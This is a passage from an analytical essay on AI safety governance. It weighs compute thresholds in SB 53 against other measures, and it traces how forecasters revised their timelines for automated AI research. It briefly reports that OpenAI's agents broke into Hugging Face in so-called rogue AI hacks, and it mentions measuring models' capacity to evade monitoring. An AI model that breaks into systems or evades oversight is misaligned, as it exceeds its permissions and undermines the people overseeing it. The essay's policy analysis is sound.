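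A threshold also spares developers whose models are unlikely to be dangerous. Sacks objected to a proposed limit of 10²⁵ because smaller companies would bear costs that better-funded rivals could afford. That is a fair objection to lowering the number sharply, but a weaker one if the law also exempts companies with low revenue. SB 53 already applies some duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

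Pachocki would base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. That would capture improvements in method that a count of operations misses, but loss can be a poor guide to a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a much lower score, 137 compared with 149.

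Loss can also overstate how quickly models are improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. Models' measured abilities did not accelerate nearly as much. A company under a limit on loss could also rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might create new safety problems.

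Anthropic would combine measures of a model's final abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new systems is done by AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would keep counting compute but also consider what companies use it for. In their example, a company cuts the share of compute it uses to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. They warn that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of their method, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

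Compute is therefore best defended as a first filter, with some way to add models that it misses. The case against using it alone is now strong. But the mistake concerns how to recognise a dangerous model, and it doesn't show that automated research is the wrong danger to prepare for. That danger may be harder to contain if powerful models are cheaper to train than people thought. The evidence supports the second premise for compute, one measure within the framing, but doesn't settle whether the framing itself is right.

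### Whether planners change their minds

Fixated doctors in Rudolph's study kept returning to their first diagnosis, whereas the AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions.

| Date | What the forecasters reported |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* shows AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 |
| February 2026 | Progress is at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put that change between late 2027 and mid-2029 |
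| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's middle estimate for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts move slightly earlier, with new methods |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

The February figure comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own scenario against events and published the result even though it showed they had expected progress too soon. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates forward again. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses", and they introduced two other methods.

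The largest change came in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They accepted that their model had been wrong, published possible reasons and asked readers for corrections.

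This is good evidence that these planners respond to contrary facts, at least about dates. But the estimate is imprecise, since METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible, and it covers only one company. Lifland and colleagues list several methods that point to 2027 or 2028, but more than one of them uses data from or about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Hashim and colleagues report that the same estimate led to wider fears of imminent catastrophe. If it is too high, many people will have made the same mistake at once. OpenAI published similar but less alarming evidence the following week, which makes a complete false alarm less likely.

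Forecasters can also change their dates without changing their view of the main danger. In November, as in *AI 2027*, that danger was a company using automated researchers with harmful goals to build still more powerful AI. In one of their methods, the forecasters kept their existing model of AI progress, discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate, and read new dates from the rest. This is a sensible way to update a forecast, but it can't reveal a danger that the model doesn't represent. The forecasters also considered changing the model but reached no firm conclusion.

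Their framing may have stayed the same because the evidence supports it. News that AI is accelerating AI research is what someone worried about automated research should expect. But it is weak evidence about whether a small group would misuse the resulting systems or whether people would gradually lose influence. To test the framing, planners would also need to agree in advance on signals that would support the rival pictures. For example, a government that starts replacing soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only its leader should prompt a review, even if no company has crossed a limit on training.

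Other planners have changed their plans after criticism. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), safety advocates complained in October that a leaked draft of Anthropic's bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it. But some critics may keep quiet. Dan Hendrycks, who signed the November statement against Anthropic, said numerous safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but feared losing funding or relationships if they signed. He was campaigning for the statement and didn't name the groups. If he is right, safety groups agree less than they appear to, and Anthropic would hear fewer objections than it should.

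Laws take longer to change than forecasts. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that an early version of the bill let California's attorney general change its definitions directly, but the final version only has officials recommend changes to the legislature. The officials' first review is due by 1 January 2027. They accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, but they must still consider recent evidence, so they could take the disclosure into account.

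The law's definition of a serious incident also proved too narrow. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state decided the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold. That threshold, which is separate from the one for compute, depends largely on harm such as death or injury. Within four months of the attack, the governor's advisers had recommended wider incident reporting and standards for all AI companies. That was quick for a government, but the legislature still has to act.

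None of this shows that sharing a framing caused the delays. Legislatures are also slow, and often slower, when their members disagree. The idea that agreement itself discourages questions rests mainly on Santos and colleagues' business game. Unlike the teams in that game, AI planners publish their reasoning and have critics who want to prove them wrong. A closer test would measure whether groups of planners who agreed more before surprising news took longer to change their plans after it.

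### Compared with having no common plan

Even if joint planning makes mistakes slower to correct, having no common plan could be worse. Each company may want everyone to slow down but fear that its rivals would overtake it if it slowed down alone. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each company does better by racing, so both race and get 1. If a common plan took 2 points from any company that raced, slowing down would be the better choice for both.

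Hashim and colleagues quote a report that some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors wouldn't, and that Dario Amodei rejected the idea. Companies may also need legal permission to cooperate, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wants an exemption so that companies can coordinate on safety.

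A majority of the five judges could outvote a mistaken member, but if a single company can cause a catastrophe, the others can't outvote it, so correlated errors have a different effect here. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that its next model is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they all follow one standard and are right or wrong together, the chance is only 10%. Sharing a standard therefore reduces the risk that any company fails, as long as the standard is no worse than their separate judgements. But if the standard fails, all five companies fail together, and none has a safer system ready to help contain the damage.

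A simple calculation shows when a common plan is worth having. Let p be the probability that its framing is right, G the benefit of coordinating on a correct framing, and L the extra harm, compared with having no common plan, if the framing is wrong. The plan is better than none if

p × G > (1 − p) × L.

Planners would do better without a common plan only if the extra harm, L, were more than 2.3 times the benefit at p = 0.7, or larger than the benefit at p = 0.5. Nobody can estimate these quantities well, but planners can reduce L without knowing which framing is right. Inspectors with access to the companies, secure computing centres and the authority to stop a dangerous system would help against both runaway research and an attempted coup, as long as no single leader controls them. A limit on one measure of training would help in fewer situations.

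GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a related dilemma. Governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is partly an attempt to avoid this dilemma by requiring companies to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules. Its success depends on which models and incidents companies have to report, and the 10²⁶ threshold has probably excluded some of the most informative ones.

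Joint planning has already helped expose a mistake. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November to support his proposal for common limits. Within two weeks, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures and remarked that companies rarely share such data. If neither company had been interested in a common limit, outsiders might still believe that nearly all leading models use more than 10²⁶ operations. Both men want a slower, safer approach to automated research but disagree about how to measure it. Their disagreement is useful because each has published numbers that the other can check. Companies would lose much of that benefit if they adopted one measure and stopped publishing the rest.
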